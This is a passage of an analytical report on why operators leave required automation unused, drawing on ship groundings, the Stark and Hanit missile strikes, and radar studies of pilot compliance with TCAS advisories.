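# Required but unused: gaps between prescribed and actual use of fielded automation

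## What counts as a gap between prescribed and actual use

On 10 March 2025 the container ship Solong hit an anchored tanker off the Yorkshire coast, and one of the Solong's crew died. In *R v Vladimir Motin*, the sentencing judge (Baker, 2026) found that the captain had routinely sailed without the bridge watch alarm required by SOLAS, the international convention on safety at sea.

A watch alarm sounds through the ship if nobody on the bridge presses a button at set intervals. The Solong's alarm had been off, possibly for months, according to The Maritime Executive's *Solong Captain Denies Falling Asleep Before Hitting Stena Immaculate* (2026).

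Operators in armed forces, airlines, hospitals and courts do not always follow rules that require them to use automated equipment. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a guide to testing military systems from the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American non-profit research body, says that many pieces of fielded equipment are "left behind, turned off, or ignored" whatever the official plan for their use. Its only source for this is a confidential communication cited in a footnote, so the claim needs evidence from elsewhere.

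The gap matters because equipment that does well in a trial helps in service only if people use it there. Suppose a warning device prevents eight in ten accidents of a certain kind when it is on. If operators have it on half the time, and the other half is no riskier, it prevents four in ten. It may well prevent fewer, since an officer who means to sleep on watch has the strongest reason to switch off the alarm. Under the definition in Tate (2021), *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a trustworthy system must do its job and avoid doing harm, and the people who work with it must dependably use it correctly. Tate cites AI aids for reading medical images that helped physicians find cancers in controlled experiments but raised costs without improving detection in the clinic. Non-use need not explain that failure. Tate passes on the explanation that people behave differently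 when they know they are in an experiment, which is also a reason to doubt any use rate measured in a trial.

### Who prescribes use

The weakest prescription is the concept of operations (CONOPS), which describes who should use a system, how, and in what circumstances. Planners write it and testers design trials around it, but operators may never read it. They must follow it only if someone with authority turns it into an order.

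Standing orders are binding within the organisation that issues them, and a seaman who breaks one answers to the employer. For example, the cargo ship BBC Marmara ran aground off the west coast of Scotland in July 2021. The *Report on the investigation of the grounding of the general cargo vessel* (2023), by Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), records that the owner's safety management system included a standing order on the watch alarm.

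Regulations and treaties carry more force because inspectors and courts enforce them, though the penalty can be indirect. The jury convicted the Solong's captain of gross negligence manslaughter, and at sentencing Baker gave the captain's good record much less weight because of the SOLAS breach. Checklists are harder to classify, because a checklist generally has whatever force the airline's or hospital's manual gives it, and professionals often keep some freedom to depart from it for a reason they can defend.

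### The gap as a rate

An occasion of prescribed use is one event in which a rule required the equipment. The use gap is then a fraction:

use gap = (occasions of prescribed use on which operators did not use the equipment as prescribed) ÷ (all occasions of prescribed use)

The size of a use gap can depend on the unit counted. For example, a ship might have three officers who stand equal watches, one of whom always switches the watch alarm off while the other two leave it on. The gap is a third if we count watches, but 100% if we count voyages and treat any lapse as a failure of the whole voyage. Counting ships with a working alarm aboard would show no gap, because it measures installation instead of use.

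Accident reports cannot show how often the alarm goes unused, because investigators board a ship after something has gone wrong and do not count the watches that officers on other ships stood with the alarm on. The reports do give details about how non-use happens.

### Five forms of non-use

1. Operators leave the equipment behind or never set it up. Imagine a patrol with orders to carry a radio jammer, which stays in the vehicle because it is heavy.

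2. Operators leave it in standby or in a lesser mode, as with the close-in defensive gun of the American frigate Stark in 1987. Weak settings have a similar effect. The crew of BBC Marmara had put "inappropriate" limits on the ship's electronic chart system, according to The Maritime Executive's *UK MAIB Watch Officer Was Sleeping and Likely Drunk as Cargo Ship*.

3. Operators switch it off or mute it. In October 2024 the master of the cargo ship Kairit came to the bridge to find alarms ringing, the chief officer asleep and the ship 1.5 nautical miles off course, heading for the Danish coast. The watch alarm was off, as MSIU's *MV Kairit Final Safety Investigation Report* (2025) notes (MSIU is Malta's marine accident investigator).

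4. The equipment runs, and operators ignore or override it. BBC Marmara missed a planned turn, and its chart system sounded an alarm 15 times before the ship changed course.

5. Operators run it for form's sake and do the work another way. A court official, say, decides on bail first and fills in the risk-assessment tool afterwards to match. BBC Marmara's crew did something similar on paper: the log showed a lookout on the bridge on a night when, apart from a social visit, the second officer was alone there.

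These forms can combine. About an hour after that burst of alarms, BBC Marmara's chart system sounded again to warn of the island ahead, and two minutes later the ship was aground. The second officer was asleep, and the voyage recorder had been picking up snores for about forty minutes. He did not decide to ignore the warning, but the occasion still counts as a gap because the definition depends on what happened, whatever the reason. The warning went unheard partly because the crew had disabled the one alarm meant to keep someone awake to hear the others, which is an example of the third form.

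Failing to act on an alert is not always a gap, though. That same night, the coastguard's monitoring system raised an alarm when BBC Marmara entered a zone meant to detect ships straying from the recommended route. The officer on duty acknowledged the alarm but took no further action because the ship seemed to be heading back towards the route. If the procedure leaves the response to the officer's judgement, the officer used the system as prescribed, even though the decision turned out badly.

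### Breakdowns, exceptions and over-reliance

Failed equipment belongs in a separate count, because including it in the use gap would blame operators for a maintenance problem. But failure and non-use are easy to confuse. When the container ship NCL Salten ran aground in Norway in May 2025, the second officer admitted that he had fallen asleep but maintained that no alarm had sounded, which might suggest a fault. The Maritime Executive's *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded* (2025) reports that an inspection then confirmed the watch alarm had been off before the grounding. The distinction can also blur when an alarm really is faulty, but the crew prefers it silent and never reports the fault.

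Authorised exceptions do not count in the denominator, because the rule did not require use on those occasions. An exception is authorised only if someone entitled to grant it did so. The Solong's captain told the court that he had sent his lookout to help with repairs because visibility never fell below two nautical miles. MAIB's preliminary report described patchy visibility that morning and criticised the absence of a lookout. This case concerns a person rather than a device, but operators who leave a device off may well give the same kind of reason, and an exception that an operator grants himself is hard to tell from a breach.

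Over-reliance is the opposite failure. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) gives the common definition, which is that people adopt a system's output when it is wrong or delegate to the system when they should not. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) retells a standard case, the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The crew had no use gap for the navigation system. They could still have had one for another instrument, if a rule required them to check their position against it and they did not, so gaps have to be counted separately for each device and rule.

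### Why a use gap need not be disuse

The usual vocabulary for this field comes from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. They define use as operators voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, and they name false alarms as a common cause. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how it affects the performance of the people who must work with it.

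A use gap compares conduct with a rule, while disuse implies that using the automation would have helped. Use gaps should therefore not all be classed as disuse, a term from a scheme that treats use as voluntary and so fits compulsory use awkwardly. The captain of the Solong broke the rule, so his watch that morning counts towards the gap. Whether it was also disuse depends on whether the alarm would have done any good. Baker declined to find that it would have prevented the collision, calling the idea speculative. He concluded that the captain had failed to notice the danger ahead, and a captain can press the alarm's button on time without keeping a lookout.

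An operator who breaks the rule is sometimes right. If a company order had told the Royal Majesty's crew to steer only by their navigation system, they would have run aground by obeying it and might have saved the ship by breaking it. Managers who impose such an order come close to abuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense. A high use gap is therefore a reason to examine the rule and the equipment as well as the operators, but it does not show which of them is at fault.

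### Trust, reliance and silence

A use gap is also not a reliable measure of distrust, because operators can trust a system and still not use it. Porter and colleagues treat trust as a belief that one can depend on something when one is vulnerable, and Lee and See treat it as an attitude that rests on beliefs. Both describe a state of mind, whereas reliance is behaviour. According to Lee and See, beliefs about the automation shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. An operator who trusts a system and intends to use it may lack the time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

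A crew can reject a device without doubting its reliability. BBC Marmara's crew thought the watch alarm "an inconvenient distraction" and often disabled it. This doesn't suggest that they found it unreliable, since an alarm that never worked would have distracted nobody. An officer can also use the alarm without relying on it. If he leaves it on and keeps a proper lookout, he is using it as prescribed but putting in as much effort as he would without it. An order can get the alarm switched on, but it has much less influence on how far the officer relies on it, which is one reason to be wary of the claim that compulsory use makes trust irrelevant.

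For equipment that gives alerts, a finer distinction is needed, between compliance and reliance. The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer first suggested it in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), and later treated it in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* as a distinction between two forms of response to a warning system. Compliance is responding to the alarm when it sounds. Reliance, in his narrower sense of the word, is taking the system's silence to mean that all is well and turning to other tasks. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes the two as somewhat independent, with different factors affecting each. For example, a pilot might respond promptly to every alert but still not trust the system when it is silent.

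The form of the gap affects what an observer can count. A recording can show an unanswered alert and when it occurred. An operator who doesn't trust the absence of alerts and keeps checking everything by hand may leave no such record and usually breaks no rule, but the promised saving in workload is lost. Measuring use by the share of alerts answered misses the third form, switching the automation off, because a watch alarm that is off produces no alerts for an officer to leave unanswered.

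### Two hard examples

Whether a gap exists depends on which document actual use is compared with. Suppose a warship's CONOPS assumes that the defensive system runs in automatic mode in dangerous waters, but standing orders leave the mode to the captain, who chooses standby. There is no gap against the orders, because they require a judgement and the captain made one, though perhaps a poor one. This comparison bears on whether the captain did anything wrong. There is a gap against the CONOPS, and testers who assumed automatic mode credited the ship with protection it lacks, so their results may not carry over to the sea. A use rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which rule it refers to.

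The captain's discretion also has limits. If the orders require automatic mode once an unidentified aircraft comes within a stated distance, leaving the system in standby after that is a gap on either reading. It is also a gap on either reading if the system is in standby only because the last watch left it there. Lee and See point out that reliance is often a matter of degree across many modes, so testers will usually learn more from a record of the time spent in each mode than from a yes-or-no record of use.

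Ergonomists distinguish prescribed work, the job as manuals and orders describe it, from work as done. They expect to find a difference almost anywhere, and much of it is harmless and some of it necessary, since no manual foresees everything. The use gap is the part of that difference that concerns a required piece of equipment and that could be counted. The other example is a rule that nobody has enforced for years, which the crew may no longer think of as a rule. A similar drift preceded an accident that involved no automation. A bosun on the bulk carrier World Prize fell overboard and died in October 2025 while the crew were preparing a ladder. Investigators found that the unsafe method had become normal practice and that the ship's safety climate put documenting compliance ahead of managing risk, according to Baird Maritime's *Unsafe pilot ladder rigging, lack of protective equipment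 cited in fatal man*.

It is workable to treat a rule in that condition as in force until the body that issued it withdraws it, and to count the occasions it covers. One could argue that such a rule no longer prescribes anything, but the Solong case suggests otherwise. SOLAS still applied despite a long habit of sailing without the alarm, and the judge treated that habit as a knowing breach.

The reason a rule went unenforced affects how to interpret a use gap. MAIB found that BBC Marmara's owners and managers had no means of learning whether crews were using the watch alarm, and the crew were falsifying records to satisfy audits and inspections, so the managers had not consented to the disuse. If they had known about it and ignored it for years, the crew would have been following the real instruction and breaking only the written one, and it would have been up to the managers to enforce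 the order or cancel it. Some old rules simply remain in the manual after the equipment they were written for is gone, and a use gap of 100% may then require only an amended manual.

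## Military equipment found off, muted or in standby

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the American frigate Stark, which was patrolling the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. Both hit, killing 37 sailors. The crew fired no weapons or chaff, although the Stark carried a gun designed to shoot down missiles, launchers for chaff (decoy material that confuses a missile's radar) and a receiver meant to warn of an attack.

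Nineteen years later, a missile launched from the Lebanese shore hit the Israeli corvette Hanit while its main defences were off or in standby. Both navies held inquiries, so we can ask the same questions about each ship: what rule applied, what state the equipment was in, who chose that state and why, and whether distrust of the equipment contributed. The public record is weakest on the rule, and there is a gap between prescribed and actual use only if a rule required the equipment to be on.

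### The Stark's gun

The gun was a Phalanx, a radar-controlled Gatling gun that fires at missiles within about a mile of the ship. In automatic mode it fires by itself. Unnamed officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* said that in manual mode it holds fire, but its radar keeps tracking and should sound an alarm.

Accounts differ on what state the gun was in when the missiles came, though none puts it in automatic. The captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters three days later that the crew normally kept it in manual and were switching it to automatic when the first missile hit (Los Angeles Times, *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*). Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the Navy's formal investigation, found that the gun stayed in standby throughout the attack and that nobody had switched it even to manual. The U.S. Navy (2018) released a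 redacted copy of his findings of fact under freedom-of-information law. According to a U.S. Naval Institute essay on the attack, the gun was off until about a minute before impact, when the watch put it in standby.

Sharp's version deserves the most weight. His team cross-examined everyone involved, and Brindel's early account also conflicts with the findings on the simpler matter of where he was. Brindel said he was in the ship's command centre during the attack, but Sharp found that he had gone to his cabin about ten minutes earlier and stayed there until the first missile hit.

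Brindel avoided automatic mode because he thought the gun might shoot at harmless low-flying aircraft. He distrusted its ability to identify threats by itself, but not its ability to hit a missile. An industry source disputed his reason, telling reporters that a crew could set the gun to look only for objects moving at the speed of a rocket. Pentagon officials would not discuss whether the Stark's gun was in manual because the crew couldn't make it discriminate in this way. The limit Brindel described may therefore have been real, or he may have been mistaken about it.

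Even if we accept the reason, it doesn't explain why the gun was in standby. A captain who fears that a gun will fire on its own can keep it in manual, where it cannot do so but should still give warning. The findings do not record anyone choosing standby for a stated purpose that evening. According to them, the man assigned to operate the gun left for the toilet at about 20:50, with permission from the senior technician but without telling the officer in charge of the watch, and had not come back when the Iraqi aircraft turned towards the ship at 21:05. The gun may have been in standby simply because nobody was there to change it.

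In July 1988 Brindel gave more detail about the pressure to hold fire. He said that an American warship had nearly shot down an Iranian 747 full of pilgrims, in 1985 as he recalled, and that the Navy had drilled the incident into every commander in the Gulf. Navy officials could not immediately confirm this, according to the contemporary news story reprinted in Time's *Those Who Cannot Remember the Past…* (2012). Brindel had left the Navy in disgrace and had an obvious interest in the explanation. But the danger he described was real enough, since the American cruiser Vincennes had shot down an Iranian airliner the day before the interview, killing 290 people. He thought the Stark's fate had probably influenced the Vincennes's captain.

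The readable parts of the investigation contain no order to keep the Stark's Phalanx gun in automatic mode. The rules of engagement made the commander responsible for taking all possible measures to protect his ship, and added that American forces did not intend to absorb a first attack. A duty that broad leaves the gun's mode to the captain's judgement. Censors removed much of the text, including all of Sharp's opinions, and may also have removed a more specific order. The most famous fact about the Stark is that its Phalanx was not in automatic, but the public evidence does not prove that this was a use gap. It would be one only if the plan for using the gun assumed automatic mode.

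### Would it have helped?

The gun might not have worked even if somebody had flipped the switch, though one of the Los Angeles Times's unnamed sources was sure that it would have. The missiles struck from ahead and to the left, near the limit of the arc that the gun could cover, and the U.S. Naval Institute essay suggests that they may have come in along the edge of its blind zone. The ship never turned to bring its weapons to bear.

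In a trial off Puerto Rico three days before the attack, a frigate of the Stark's class repeatedly failed to deal with drones that imitated Exocets, according to unnamed officials cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Frigate Reportedly Failed Exocet Test*. One of them said that the ship's other radars had tracked the drones and that only the Phalanx's own radar had missed them. If he was right, the Phalanx might also fail to fire at a real missile, which was a reason to distrust it apart from Brindel's worry that it would fire at the wrong target.

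The House Armed Services Committee held that the Stark could not have ruled out a hit, but that its crew had neglected steps that would have made one less likely. Probably no one can say more than that, but it is enough to call some of the non-use on board disuse.

### Empty seats and unreported faults

The stronger evidence of a use gap on the Stark concerns staffing. The ship was supposed to be in Condition III, in which a third of the crew are at battle stations and, according to the U.S. Naval Institute essay, someone mans every weapon and sensor. Sharp found two crucial positions vacant as the aircraft began its attack run. One belonged to the absent operator, who looked after both the Phalanx and a fire-control radar, and the other to the weapons control officer. When the officer in charge finally ordered an ensign to take the weapons console, the ship's second-in-command, who had come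 in to discuss routine administrative matters, was sitting at it and had to get up.

Nobody had armed the chaff launchers either. At about 21:08 a sailor asked permission to arm them, ran up on deck, and finished in about 45 seconds. The first missile hit at 21:09. The crew armed the launchers as soon as they believed they were in danger, so distrust was not the obstacle.

Iraqi aircraft flew over American warships every day, and the officer in charge expected this one to fly past. He gave little or no credence to the idea that it would attack, although intelligence briefings had warned of indiscriminate attacks. According to the U.S. Naval Institute essay, newcomers to the Gulf also came to believe that American radar aircraft were monitoring the whole airspace. If so, the crew's confidence in one automated system helps explain why they neglected the others.

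The captain and the watch also had different beliefs about which condition was set. Condition III had two versions, White and Yellow, and the captain believed he had set Yellow. The officer in charge, the ensign and one of the radar operators all believed the ship was in White, which, according to the essay, is why the ensign had not set up his console. An observer who knew the captain's intentions would have counted a gap between prescribed and actual use, although the watch believed they were following orders. The captain was only one deck away, but his order had not reached them. More discipline would not have closed the gap, because the crew needed to be told which condition applied.

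Some of the Stark's equipment was also faulty. The Phalanx had intermittently failed one of its standard tests, and engineers later traced the fault to a badly connected wire. Brindel and the head of his combat systems department knew about the problem before the ship sailed, but did not file the report the Navy uses to track broken equipment. Brindel's reasons were that the gun still worked in an emergency mode and a replacement part was on order. The ship's automatic system for detecting and tracking aircraft was also out of action, and nobody had reported that either.

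These faults count as breakdowns, not non-use, but the failure to report them made the records unreliable for anyone ashore trying to work out how common either was. On the day of the attack, the Stark had sent the Pentagon its routine readiness statement without mentioning trouble with the Phalanx, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*. In June, a Pentagon account printed by the Los Angeles Times (1987) still described the ship as on patrol with all its weapons systems operational. An analyst who relied on such statements would have recorded the Stark as having a working, fully available missile defence.

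The maintenance log also recorded that calibration of the Phalanx was overdue. A crew must fire the gun periodically to calibrate it, and the Stark's crew had not done so for eight weeks. Sharp found that they mistakenly thought the rules allowed them to fire it for calibration only in designated gunnery areas.

### The muted warning

The plainest example of distrust on the Stark involves the SLQ-32, an electronic receiver that identified radar signals and could sound an alarm for an incoming missile. The sailor at its main console had turned the sound off. According to the U.S. Naval Institute essay, he said afterwards that the alarm went off too easily and distracted him from analysing other signals.

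The operator distrusted the receiver's alarm but kept using the receiver for everything else. The crew learned from it that the fighter's radar had locked on to the ship, first at 21:02 and again at about 21:08. He had muted the alarm to do the rest of his job better, which makes him more sympathetic than an officer who switches off a watch alarm to sleep, though both left a ship without a warning that its designers had counted on. How often an alarm must be wrong before ignoring it becomes reasonable depends mostly on how rare real attacks are.

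The essay cites no order that required the sound to be on, so it is unclear whether he broke a rule. It is also unclear whether the sound would have made any difference. Neither of the two men at the receiver saw a missile warning on the screen, although specialists insisted that the symbol was very hard to miss. The receiver's library of missile signals may have been out of date, a problem the Navy admitted. If the receiver never recognised the Exocets, the alarm would not have sounded even with the sound on.

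Three days earlier, the crew of the American destroyer Coontz had responded more readily to an approaching Iraqi Mirage. When it was 39 miles away, they radioed it to ask for identification. While waiting for an answer, they turned the ship broadside, put an anti-aircraft missile on its launcher and armed the chaff. The aircraft never turned towards the ship. On the Stark, a radar operator asked permission to radio the approaching aircraft when it was 43 miles away, but the officer in charge told him to wait, and no message went out until the first missile was already in the air. Both crews had the same rules of engagement and faced a similar aircraft, so the rules alone cannot explain the Stark's passivity.

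### The Hanit and its changing explanation

On 14 July 2006, two days into Israel's war with Hezbollah, a Chinese-designed C-802 missile hit the stern of the Israeli warship Hanit about ten miles off Beirut, killing four sailors. The Hanit was one of the best defended ships of its size. An early article by Norman Polmar for the U.S. Naval Institute lists its defenses as 64 Barak missiles for shooting down aircraft and other missiles, a Phalanx gun, jammers, and more decoys for its weight than any other warship carried.

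The first explanation for their silence closely resembled Brindel's. The day after the attack, Greenberg reported in *Inquiry* that the ship's interception system could automatically engage any approaching missile or aircraft, and that the navy had not activated it because so many Israeli aircraft were in the area. A news report quoted by the naval blogger CDR Salamander (2006) said the fear was that the system would mistake friendly aircraft for enemy ones and shoot at them. The blogger supposed that somebody up the chain of command had accepted a small risk of a missile to avoid a larger risk of killing Israeli pilots. Polmar thought the ship's captain had apparently made the decision.

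On that version, the Hanit would be a case of deliberate, authorised restraint, and probably not a use gap. But according to Greenberg, in *Ship crew didn't realize missile threat*, the official inquiry that Brigadier-General Nir Maor completed in November found that an officer on board had switched off some of the defences about an hour before the strike without telling the captain. The captain had not decided to leave them off, because he did not know they were off.

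Accounts of Maor's findings disagree about who the officer was. The Jerusalem Post's report of November 2006 called him a "senior naval officer". About two months later, Katz's article in the same newspaper, *Halutz wont oust Navy officers*, called him a "low-ranking electronics officer". The trade paper Defense News, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Don't Blame the Ship*, called him an electronic warfare systems officer. His rank matters because a senior officer might have had some authority to make such a decision, and a junior one almost certainly did not.

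They also differ on what he did. According to The Jerusalem Post, he deactivated the Barak, but according to the Examiner's quotation, he put the active defences into standby. A longer Defense News article, which a forum user posted in full or nearly so (Herc the Merc (2007), in *Full details of the Hezbullah INS Hanit kill*), may reconcile the two. It says that the Barak was deactivated, while the Phalanx, the decoy launchers and the electronic warfare suite were in working order but in standby. A forum copy is a poor substitute for the original, but this one is consistent with the other reports.

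The reason given had also changed. Naval officers now said that the officer had switched off the Barak because nobody knew that Hezbollah had such missiles. But military intelligence said that it had told the navy in 2003, and on the morning of the attack an officer had raised the possibility and been told by his seniors that it was imaginary. The navy's commander, David Ben-Bashat, called the unauthorised switch-off a major problem but attributed it to the navy's general belief that there was no missile threat.

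Distrust of the equipment played a part only in the first explanation. The two explanations are compatible, because an officer who saw no missile threat would have had little to lose by switching off a system that might hit an Israeli jet. But the better-supported reading is that he thought the system unnecessary. The press accounts of Maor's findings do not give friendly aircraft as his motive, and the inquiry had months to question him, whereas the first explanation appeared within a day. He may have fully trusted the system to shoot down a missile but expected no missiles.

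It is harder to say which rule the officer broke, because none of these accounts quotes an order that the Barak must be on. Navy sources said at the outset that they would have turned it on if they had known about the missiles, which suggests that its use depended on the assessed threat. The inquiry does establish that the officer made the decision without informing the captain. If the ship's orders reserved that decision for the captain, and it would be strange if they did not, the officer made an exception he had no authority to make, and the hour before the strike counts towards the gap between prescribed and actual use.

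The punishments support the same conclusion. The navy removed the electronics officer from his post and barred him from serving on its ships. It reprimanded the captain and denied him a combat post in his next assignment. This is weak evidence, because navies also punish people for bad luck, and probably no one would have lost his post over an hour of standby if no missile had come that night.

The crew also chose not to tell the captain that one of the main radars had a fault. According to Greenberg's account of the inquiry, the ship would have stayed in port if the fault had come to light before the mission. The fault was less serious according to the Defense News text. It shortened the radar's range but did not affect its accuracy, and the shorter range would still have been enough so close to the coast if the crew had been operating the radar properly. As on the Stark, the ship's officers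 kept using a defective system and did not report its defects.

### Three opinions about the missile

Whether the Hanit's defences could have saved it is also disputed. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary, Maor's panel concluded that the navy should have thwarted the attack. Ben-Bashat disagreed. Two nearby ships had detected the missile but mistaken it for a returning Israeli jet, so he argued that the Hanit would have been hit even with everything switched on.

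His argument assumes that a person would have had to identify the missile first. In automatic mode, the system would not have waited for that judgement. But automatic mode is also most dangerous when the sky is full of returning jets that trained crews could not tell from a missile. If the other ships' mistake is evidence that the operators could not have saved the Hanit, it is also evidence that the fear of shooting down a friendly aircraft was reasonable.

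In the technical study *Attack on INS Hanit!*, Carlson infers from the shape of the damage that the missile came from directly behind the ship and exploded against a crane on the helicopter deck. The ship's own superstructure would have blocked the Phalanx, whatever its mode. The Barak would have had a brief chance to stop the missile, but only in automatic mode. On this analysis, leaving the Phalanx in standby made no difference that night, but switching off the Barak removed a chance, perhaps a slim one, of protecting the ship.

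The verdict blaming people rather than equipment calls for a little caution. Defense News reported that the inquiry had supported what the navy and industry had contended, and the Barak's makers had a foreign customer, the Indian navy. Maor's finding of no technical errors in the Barak may well be correct, but it was also convenient. Because the system was off, it had not been tested against the missile that hit the ship.

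Equipment can also be out of use because the crew needs to run something that interferes with it. Polmar compares the Hanit with the British destroyer Sheffield, which an Exocet missile hit during the Falklands War in 1982. The Sheffield's electronic detection gear was working poorly at the time because the ship was using its satellite link. The crew could not have obeyed an order to use both at full effect, even if they trusted the detector and thought it useful.

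### Cases that only a disaster reveals

All three ships are known for what was off because a missile hit them. Suppose for simplicity that a missile hits a ship with its defences off whenever one comes, and that investigators always find out. The number of known cases is then roughly

known cases = ship-nights on which use was prescribed × use gap × chance of an attack on a given night

Over 10,000 ship-nights, we should expect one case if the use gap is 1% and attacks come on one night in 100, or if the gap is 50% and attacks come on one night in 5,000. A single disaster is therefore equally consistent with a navy that almost always follows its rules and one that ignores them half the time. To tell them apart, we need to know how often attacks come and, above all, what crews do on nights without an attack.

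There are almost no records of nights when a ship left its defences off and no attack came. If Brindel was right that the Stark normally kept its Phalanx out of automatic mode, the ship must have operated that way for weeks without anyone commenting on it. Nobody has reported how many other frigates in the Gulf did the same. We know how the Coontz responded to the Mirage that approached it only because people looked for a comparison after the Stark's failure.

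Disasters also give a skewed picture of the reasons for non-use. Investigators of a missile strike on a ship will find the decisions that left it exposed, but nobody investigates the night when a gun would have fired on an airliner had it not been in standby. Captains who restrict a weapon's use may be preventing accidents like the Vincennes's downing of an airliner, and prevented accidents leave no record. We cannot take the stated motives at face value either, because people give them after the deaths, to investigators who may end their careers. Both the Stark's captain and the Israeli navy gave accounts in the first days that the inquiries later contradicted.

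Sharp's investigation found that, by the time of the attack, the Stark's crew had let the Phalanx's calibration lapse for eight weeks. The ship's own reports also showed that it had not locked its fire-control radar on to any aircraft since joining the force in the Gulf. The crew were not obliged to lock on to every passing aircraft, so this may not have been a breach. The calibration lapse was a breach, and it would have been in the maintenance log even if the Iraqi pilot had not fired. Every other ship with a Phalanx kept such a log, so anyone who went through them all could have worked out what share of the fleet was overdue for calibration without waiting for a ship to be attacked.

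## Measured rates of non-use in transport, hospitals and courts

Few records exist of times when a warship's defences were off but no missile came. Civil aviation keeps much better records for one device, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which instructs pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes dangerously close. When TCAS issues an instruction, the aircraft's transponder sends a copy to radar stations on the ground, and the radar also records what the aircraft did next. Researchers can therefore count the instructions that pilots ignored without harm, as well as the few that ended in an accident.

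Pilots have to obey the instruction, even though it is officially called a resolution advisory. Guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, requires crews to disengage the autopilot and follow the advisory promptly, even if an air traffic controller has told them to do something else. *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss civil aviation regulator FOCA, describes the same duty.

Pilots learn to follow an advisory unless doing so would endanger the aircraft (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007, *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*). IATA's guidance adds that crews must keep to their company's procedures, which may differ. A radar record cannot show whether a pilot who did not follow an advisory had a permitted reason, so any use gap calculated from radar will include some authorised exceptions.

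### What TCAS expects of the pilot

TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft once a second to work out their distance and altitude, and projects their paths forward in straight lines. If it predicts a collision within 20 to 48 seconds, depending on altitude, a recorded voice says "traffic, traffic" and the pilot starts looking for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, the resolution advisory follows 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision.

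To choose the advisory, TCAS compares a climb with a descent and picks whichever gives more separation. It then selects the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that achieves a minimum distance. Its advisories never include turns, because its estimate of the other aircraft's bearing is too rough. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate over a data link so they don't send both pilots the same way.

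TCAS calculations assume that the pilot reacts within five seconds and then accelerates at 0.25 g until the aircraft reaches the required vertical speed, which is 1,500 feet per minute for a climb advisory. A pilot who reacts late or gently gets less separation than TCAS calculated. This makes it hard to say what counts as following an advisory, and published rates differ mostly because researchers define it differently.

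### Boston, 2005 to 2006

In 2002, two aircraft equipped with TCAS collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew did not follow its advisory. The American aviation regulator then asked MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which had helped develop TCAS, to watch for similar encounters. From June 2005 to January 2006, the laboratory used a radar in Lexington, Massachusetts, to monitor about 200,000 flight hours within 60 nautical miles. It recorded 1,725 advisories of all types, about nine a day.

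Kuchar and Drumm examined how pilots responded to the climb advisories. Pilots reacted within five seconds and reached 1,500 feet per minute in only 13% of cases. In 63%, they maneuvered in the right direction but more slowly or gently than TCAS was designed for, and in 24% they maneuvered in the opposite direction.

The use gap for these advisories could therefore be 87% if weak responses count as non-use, or 24% if they count as following. The lower figure is closer to what most people would mean by disobedience. A pilot who starts to climb after seven seconds and reaches 1,000 feet per minute is acting on the advisory, even though the stricter measure counts the response as non-compliant. But a weak response gives less protection than TCAS was designed to provide, so a tester who wants to predict collisions also needs the stricter figure.

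The Boston results may also not apply elsewhere. Aircraft there received one advisory for every 116 flight hours, which Kuchar and Drumm put at about ten times the usual rate around European airports. They think this is partly because American controllers let pilots keep their distance from other aircraft by eye in clear weather. Two aircraft approaching parallel runways at Logan Airport may pass close enough to set off TCAS while each pilot can see the other aircraft. The pilots may then ignore the advisory or move against it, which Kuchar and Drumm believe explains some of the opposite responses.

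The timing is also rough because the radar recorded an aircraft's position only every five seconds, which is as long as the delay being measured. Some pilots who reacted in four seconds may have ended up in the slower group, and some slower pilots in the faster one.

### Two answers from the same European radar data

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a study for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, gives the most detailed public figures. It uses 12 months of radar data from the busy airspace of western and central Europe, covering more than nine million flight hours. The study excludes advisories shorter than eight seconds, which may not give a pilot time to respond, and 144 advisories that only forbade certain vertical speeds, which could not be assessed because the radar messages did not include the limits. That left 1,032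 initial advisories.

The first test, Method A, was a strict one that checked whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory. By this test, pilots followed 38% of the advisories. Their response was too weak in 24% of cases, in the opposite direction in 34%, and excessive in 5%.

Method A can class a response as too weak even when the pilot responds exactly as prescribed. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 1,000 feet per minute when TCAS orders a climb. The pilot takes the permitted five seconds to react, then accelerates upward at the prescribed rate for three seconds. This changes the vertical speed by about 1,450 feet per minute, so the aircraft is climbing at about 450 feet per minute at the eight-second mark. Method A requires at least 1,200 (the full 1,500 less 300 for measurement error).

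Michalski and Drozdowski devised a more lenient test, Method B, to deal with this. For a climb advisory, the vertical speed that a pilot must exceed at eight seconds is the smaller of two numbers:

- 1,200 feet per minute
- starting vertical speed + (3 × 483) − 300 feet per minute

The prescribed acceleration changes vertical speed by 483 feet per minute each second. In the example, the second number is about 150, so a pilot climbing at 450 feet per minute passes easily.

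By Method B, pilots followed 55% of advisories at eight seconds. They responded weakly to 31%, did not respond to 9%, moved in the opposite direction on 1% and responded too strongly to 4%. These figures cover 894 advisories and leave out some of those that told pilots to level off. The share followed is still 55% when those are included, based on a breakdown elsewhere in the study.

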